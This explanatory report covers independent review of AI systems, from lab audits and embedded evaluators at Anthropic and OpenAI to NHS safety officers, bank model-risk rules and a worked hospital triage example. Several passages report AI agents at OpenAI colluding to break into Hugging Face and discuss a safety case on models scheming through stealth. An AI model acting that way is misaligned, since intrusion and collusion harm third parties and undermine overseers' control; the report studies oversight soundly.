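Governance audits are the most relevant to pressure from sponsors, since they cover launch approvals, escalation and overrides, and they are also the cheapest. But an auditor who checks only that the right people signed off could miss that the test itself was worthless, so the laboratory should combine all three levels of audit for its most dangerous systems.

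Auditors also need the right evidence. Gomez and colleagues distinguish company policies and organisation charts, internal reports, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code. Policies show only what should have happened. To find out whether the chief product officer pressured a reviewer, an auditor needs the drafts, the messages and a private conversation with the reviewer.

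A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm, or employ a head of audit who brings in specialists. Outsiders may be more independent but add to the security risk. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement, because the head of audit can decide how much each specialist needs to see.

By one estimate, major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit might cover three launches at once, the first of which happened many months earlier. The hypothetical laboratory could have its auditors check every override within a week and examine the rest of the system once a year.

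A company may accept the friction and find the experts, but Schuett warns that the benefits still depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Auditors can face pressure too, as many North American heads of audit have, so an AI company should give them the same protection over pay and dismissal as its reviewers.

### What companies have promised in writing

Outsiders who lack access to a company can at least read its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

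The frameworks did badly on independent oversight. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. In many frameworks, it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto a launch.

As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, these scores measure only what companies' documents say, which may differ from what the companies do. A company could have excellent auditors and never mention them, or describe a committee that seldom meets. The scores also record only whether a commitment exists, regardless of its quality, and another team might have scored the same text differently. The criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also helped to produce the scores, so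 the scores partly measure agreement with one group's idea of good practice. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their rules.

The comparison is still useful because it shows what companies could promise using only commitments that already exist. On risk governance, a framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies may hesitate to make such promises because vague ones are harder to break, and California can now fine them up to $1 million for each breach of their own frameworks.

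### How much an outside auditor can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an outside audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions about just one system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues describe Level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI. They also recommend that the leading companies soon reach Level 2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no outsider can promise a board that a company has hidden nothing important from the audit.

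The proposal calls for auditors' conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This suits reviews of independence, because a March finding that reviewers were free to object may no longer hold in June if the company has since replaced their manager. The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which benefit from demand for outside assessments, so the details deserve close examination. But people who do this work also know where it goes wrong.

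Some outside review is possible with almost no inside access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review that six people carried out using published documents. Google DeepMind had argued that a model can cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it has both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an understanding of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The company clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

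The reviewers found a gap in the first step, where the company claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm but offered no case studies or formal analysis. The reviewers pointed to two disasters that required no stealth: a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital that cost it more than $460 million in 2012.

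The objection is good but has limits. Both events were accidents, and Knight's loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. They had to set one because the safety case did not define severe harm. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use at Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

These reviewers worked from public documents, so they had little access that the company could threaten to withdraw. But they could not tell from those documents whether a sponsor had influenced the safety case or the release.

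### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two were from METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the terms of their review in unusual detail.

The team was due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. It ended up spending six, because OpenAI invited it back twice in August after the team pointed out gaps in its data. The team started with about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. To check for missing records, the team chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it had a bit over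 90% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI set the period under investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. METR's account says it began on 26 June, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed before, and OpenAI added the other. All seven were about the agents and the test they were taking. The team was not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned fixes. As a result, nobody from outside examined why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, or whether anyone had pressured them to.

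METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. METR was allowed to disclose important redactions, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators could not question the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, which OpenAI had blocked even its own researchers from using. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

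Critics thought the investigating team was far too small and its questions too narrow. Some objected that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while controlling its terms, and one argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly if it could not see how the agents' cooperation began. The investigators were more positive. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) called OpenAI's sharing of staff time and data "an excellent precedent", and METR praised OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming.

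Both views are reasonable. The two return visits suggest that OpenAI wanted the account of the agents to be accurate, and the public learned much more than it would have from the company alone. But a company that chooses the questions can cooperate fully and still keep outsiders from examining its managers' decisions.

### Promises to place evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Their job would include checking whether the company followed its safety practices and reporting incidents. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Outsiders often used to test only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face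 break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for embedded evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

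Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

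The first major result came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The work began in August, before Amodei's pledge. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers.

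That may well be true, since the report was about how fast Anthropic's research is moving. METR was able to disclose how much was missing and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers know that information is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment about what it contains.

OpenAI's pilot, which began in November with four organisations, gives more limited access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short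 of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He hopes the pilot will lead to something fuller.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule keeps rumours out of a technical report. But if a reviewer told Apollo that an executive had asked her to soften a finding, and no message recorded the request, Apollo could not publish her account unless OpenAI confirmed it.

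The embedded projects announced so far examine models, training, monitoring and the pace of research, but little of the work concerns the reviewers themselves. Amodei's pledge covers adherence to safety practices, which is broad enough to include the reviewers. Either company could ask an evaluator to compare draft findings with final ones and to interview the reviewers in private.

### Why outsiders can face pressure too

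An outsider who takes no money from a company may still need its permission to do the work. In a footnote to its report on the break-in, METR acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. These concerns affected its "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stood by its conclusions.

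Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR does not qualify as one. He says it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to stand aside. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who works in the company's offices on its equipment only partly meets the second condition, even if security makes this arrangement unavoidable.

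METR opened its report by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. This openness counts in METR's favour, because an evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would be unlikely to do that. But readers cannot see what METR itself chose to leave out.

Some of the pressure comes from how companies arrange evaluators' access, so companies can reduce it by changing those arrangements. In the invented laboratory, the board's safety committee would choose two evaluators for a fixed two-year term, with a computing budget that management could not cut. Both would receive the same records, and neither would see the other's conclusions before finishing its own. They could ask about anything they came across, including executives' conduct. An outside lawyer would rule on disputed redactions within five working days.

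If the laboratory ended the arrangement early, it would have to publish its reasons, and the evaluator could publish a reply. A dismissed evaluator could then show that reply to the next company, and the chief product officer would have less to gain from dismissing one. The committee should also ask each evaluator privately once a year which findings it had softened and why. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The laboratory should therefore require a written answer to each finding before the next launch, as it does for its own reviewers.

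## Setting up review in organisations that use AI built by others

A hospital, bank or public agency that buys an AI tool may have only one reviewer, who also has another job. She cannot change the tool, and the vendor may treat its code and test data as trade secrets. By the time she hears about the tool, the sponsor may have signed a three-year contract and announced the project to the press.

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, because the vendor still wants the sale. After signing, the buyer usually pays whether or not it uses the tool, so every week of review looks like waste. *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the American Hospital Association's account of a conference panel, reports that CommonSpirit Health, an American system of 150 hospitals, was renegotiating a contract for an AI scribe, which writes up consultations. The vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements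 on patient data, so CommonSpirit dropped it.

Buyers can also try a tool on their own patients or customers before relying on it, though often without much help. An executive at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows* that many AI companies lack good tools for checking performance on the hospital's data, so Cedars-Sinai built its own.

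Small hospitals can rarely afford that. Black Book Research surveyed 182 hospital leaders in late 2025, and 80% found vendors' claims hard to verify without formal governance. Advisory Board (2025) reports that small hospitals set aside a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets for AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large systems.

Some AI never reaches a reviewer because it arrives as a new feature in software a hospital already owns. DHInsights describes committees that see the clinical tools coming "through the front door" but miss the others. A buyer therefore needs a list of every AI tool in use, and contracts that require vendors to announce new AI features.

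### Clinical safety officers in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides safety work between the company that makes a product and the organisation that uses it. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other bodies that deploy their products. Both are legal requirements under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and they cover health software in general, including AI. For a new tool, the process works like this:

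1. The manufacturer's clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, works out how the product could harm patients. The manufacturer records the hazards, the protections and the evidence in a safety case.
2. The hospital asks for those documents before it buys. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the manufacturer should provide them. NHS purchasing criteria also make suppliers name their safety officer, as Medilink's *So… Why Do I Need a Clinical Safety Officer?* explains.
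3. The hospital's own clinical safety officer assesses the risks of using the product there, with that hospital's staff, patients and other software. Another hospital that buys the same product has to do its own assessment.
4. The hospital writes a second safety case, and must not deploy the product without it.
5. The officer reassesses the risks when the product changes and when the hospital retires it.

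An officer can formally hold up a launch by refusing to complete the assessment, but no central body checks whether the assessment exists, so an executive can go ahead without one.

NHS organisations often seem to use digital products without written safety cases. In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Those that supplied figures had both safety cases for only 17.3% of the products they were using, and no documented assurance for 70.1%. Thirteen organisations had both safety cases for every product, and 16 had no documented assurance for any. These figures cover all digital products, not just AI, and a missing document does not prove that a product is dangerous or that nobody thought about its risks. It does mean that a reviewer has no safety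 case to cite when resisting pressure from an executive.

A follow-up study, which BMJ Group summarised in August 2026, found that the organisations had an average of about one full-time safety officer each. Hospital and other provider trusts averaged 1.3 full-time officers and 107 products, or about 82 products per officer. With 220 working days a year, each officer would have less than three days a year for each product (220 / 82 ≈ 2.7). The actual time was probably shorter, because officers typically had other duties.

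Eleven organisations had made the role part of a senior leader's job, such as the chief nurse's or chief clinical information officer's. A senior officer can get a meeting with the chief executive but has little time to read safety cases. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest if the chief clinical information officer is promoting the new software.

The researchers blamed poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective assurance and the treatment of the safety role as an extra duty. They proposed that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, enforce the standards. NHS England has launched a review of the standards, according to Mediformatica, but does not appear to have published the outcome.

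### Effective challenge in American banks

American banks have long had to worry about faulty models, such as a formula that underestimates how many borrowers will default. From 2011, regulators' guidance on these risks, known as SR 11-7, relied on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, well-informed people who could get a model changed. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the old wording with its replacement. The 2011 guidance made effective challenge depend on three things:

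- **Incentives.** Reviewers have more reason to object if they are separate from the people who build the model, and if the bank's pay and culture support them.
- **Competence.** They need enough technical knowledge to find the faults.
- **Influence.** They need the authority, the standing and the support of senior managers to get the faults fixed.

A reviewer who lacks any of these can fail. A hospital's lone safety officer may understand a tool well but have no influence over the executive who bought it.

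On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but now describes it in terms of expertise, independence and standing. It mentions conflicting incentives between model builders and reviewers, but not reviewers' pay.

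Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets buys a model that scores loan applications. Under the new guidance, it would first add the model to an inventory and judge how much depends on it, based on the size of the loan portfolio and the purpose of the scores. Its reviewers would then ask the vendor how the model works, what data went into it and how well it performs. The vendor may refuse to hand over the code, but the reviewers can still compare the model's scores with what happened to the bank's past borrowers. They would normally finish this review before the bank uses the model, and keep checking the model's results afterwards. Internal audit would check that the process was rigorous.

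A sponsor could exploit the guidance's exception for "an urgent business need". It lets a bank use a model before reviewers have finished validating it, as long as the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds suitable controls, such as limits on use. Because nearly every sponsor thinks their need is urgent, a bank should require someone other than the sponsor to approve early use and set an end date for it.

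The new guidance is also weaker as a threat, so a bank's reviewer can no longer count on winning an argument about a skipped validation by warning that examiners will object. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that two of the regulators also told examiners in August 2026 to concentrate on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts such risks with concerns about process and documentation.

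No one appears to have published a count of how many banks follow the guidance, and examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential. The NHS looks worse than the banks partly because figures for it are available.

### What applies to a bank's generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, so banks must use their general rules for managing risk for these systems. The regulators promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

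Bank examiners were asking about AI during routine inspections, Quartz (2026) reported in June. In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for their own examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the US government's new term for AI. It covers generative AI and agents, and has sections on vendors and on "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge". It suggests judging a tool by the harm it could do and how much it does without a person, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

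Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the OCC's framework creates no requirements for banks. The framework may still help a reviewer show an executive the questions an examiner is likely to ask. It also suggests that a person who monitors a tool should have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, which is worth making compulsory.

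### Who sits on hospital AI committees

Many hospitals have set up committees to judge AI tools. A 2026 review of published recommendations, *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, found support for including data scientists, developers, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and patients. But a 2025 survey of 36 American medical research centres, *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, found that senior leaders took part in decisions about generative AI at 94.4% of the centres, while nurses and patients were much less involved.

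Leaving nurses out of review removes people who would notice odd errors. At Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals in the western United States, an AI tool read a nurse's note about housekeeping staff preparing a room and reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". Anyone who works on a ward would spot that mistake immediately.

There is little evidence on how often these committees refuse a tool. CommonSpirit's committee has 25 members, from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and the organisation's religious mission. By July 2026 it had rejected 17 proposed uses, which shows that it can refuse, and CommonSpirit had 260 AI tools in use. If the committee had judged only those 260 tools and the 17 rejected uses, its refusal rate would be about 6%, but AHA does not report how many proposals the committee received.

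Intermountain aims to decide on each proposal within 30 days. It has written AI into the duties of every board committee, which should help warnings reach directors. But the same teams evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects in their own area, so no project needs independent approval. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend a separate team to oversee each deployment, with no members in common if possible. They also found that hospitals often make no one clearly accountable for a tool.

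*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes another hospital, where medical leaders jointly authorised a language model tool. Doctors from several specialties could raise problems at a one-hour session before launch, but they were not independent reviewers because they had helped to develop the tool.

Hospitals sometimes stop using AI tools after trying them. Mahaska Health, which has one hospital in Iowa, abandoned its separate AI pilots in 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*. It did so because the tools were unproven in real clinical work or likely to duplicate features its main software supplier was planning. This is evidence that a small hospital can change its mind, but not that a safety reviewer can make it do so.

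None of these hospitals has made clear who may overrule its committee, whereas US federal agencies had a written rule on who could waive AI safeguards. The White House budget office issued it in April 2025, requiring safeguards, including testing before use, for AI with serious effects on people. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard but had to give written reasons and report the waiver to the budget office. The report left a record outside the agency, but the officer was also responsible for promoting AI within it.

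### A minimum arrangement for one part-time reviewer

An organisation with only one reviewer cannot choose reviewers at random or hold a four-person meeting. It can still give that reviewer four low-cost protections, though nobody has tested them together.

The first is a review before anyone signs the contract. The purchasing department should refuse to issue a contract without her written finding, so that the executive cannot simply forget to ask. The contract itself should include:

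- a trial on the organisation's own data, with the right to leave if the tool fails
- access to the tool's outputs and error records
- notice before any update that could change its results
- the right to suspend use for safety reasons without paying a penalty
- permission to show the vendor's documents to an outside reviewer.

The business case should also cover the cost of checking the tool for as long as it is in use. DHInsights describes one health system where tools that moved urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list worked, but brought permanent training and compliance costs that nobody had included.

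The second protection is a right to suspend use of the tool. The reviewer is away most of the week, so someone who works with the tool every day needs this right too. Once either of them suspends it, the tool stays off until the reviewer agrees to restart it or the chief executive overrules her in writing.

Third, the organisation borrows a second reviewer. Two hospitals, for example, could lend each other a reviewer for five days a year. The visiting reviewer reads the most important cases and takes over when the regular reviewer is ill or has a conflict of interest. A hospital that the vendor pays to recommend its product would be a bad choice of partner.

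The reviewer needs direct access to a non-executive board member. They should meet for half an hour every three months, even if nothing is wrong. The board member is told whenever someone overrides the reviewer, and must agree before anyone removes her from the role.

A hospital reviewer who spends one day a week on AI tools has about 45 days a year for them. If a new tool takes eight days to review and each tool already in use takes two days a year to check, a hospital with six tools can add four more that year (6 × 2 + 4 × 8 = 44). An executive who wants to add a fifth tool should pay for more of the reviewer's time or wait until the next year.

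### A hospital buys a triage tool

Suppose an English hospital wants a tool that reads the notes of patients arriving in its emergency department and rates how urgently each needs care. In June the chief operating officer announces that the tool will go into use on 1 October. The hospital's reviewer is an anaesthetist who works as its clinical safety officer on Tuesdays.

The worst likely mistake is to tell a critically ill patient to wait. The hospital counts patients as critical if they go to intensive care, have emergency surgery or die within a day of arriving. About five patients a day meet this definition, and triage nurses currently rate 10% of them as able to wait.

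Before the hospital signs, the anaesthetist reads the manufacturer's safety case and a reviewer from a neighbouring hospital checks her assessment. They agree on the following limits with the emergency department, and the hospital writes the trial into the contract:

| Stage | What happens | Limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent pilot, about four weeks | The tool rates patients, but nurses do not see the ratings | Of 140 critical patients, it rates no more than 7 as able to wait | The two reviewers |
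| Live pilot, 12 weeks | Nurses see the rating and make the decision | Stop if nurses rate 8 or more critical patients as able to wait in one week, or if a patient dies after a nurse followed a low rating | The senior emergency nurse, or her named deputy on each shift |
| Normal use | As in the live pilot | The same, and a new silent pilot after any update that changes the ratings | The same nurse or deputy |

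A tool no better than the nurses would pass the silent pilot only about 3% of the time, while one that misses 3% of critical patients would pass about 94% of the time. The weekly limit of 8 misses is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the nurses' miss rate stays at 10%, they will reach the limit by chance in about one week out of 50. If the tool doubles that rate, they will reach it in about 40% of weeks, so the hospital would probably notice within two weeks.

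The silent pilot runs in September, and the tool rates 11 of the 140 critical patients as able to wait. The chief operating officer points out that this 8% miss rate is lower than the nurses'. It is a fair argument, but a tool no better than the nurses would do that well about a quarter of the time. The nurses had also correctly identified 9 of those 11 patients, and might have missed some of them if they had trusted the tool.

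The reviewers find that the tool ignores ambulance crews' handwritten notes. The vendor fixes this in October. The tool misses 5 of 140 in a second silent pilot in November, and the live pilot starts on 1 December, two months late.

On a Thursday in the third week, the count reaches 8. The senior nurse switches the tool off that afternoon without asking the chief operating officer or waiting for Tuesday. Her staff go back to their usual triage scale, which they have kept practising on one shift a week. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a similar rollback plan for high-risk tools in those specialties.

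When the anaesthetist returns, she discovers that the vendor updated the tool on Monday without notice. The new version treats a missing temperature reading as normal. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of which version they are running, and hers lets her find the change in an hour.

The chief operating officer wants the tool back before the New Year rush. The vendor offers to restore the old version within a day, and the anaesthetist agrees to restart it once she has checked that it gives the same ratings as before on 200 past patients. The chief operating officer also asks her to raise the weekly limit to 12. She refuses, and he can take that request to the chief executive, with a copy to her contact on the board.
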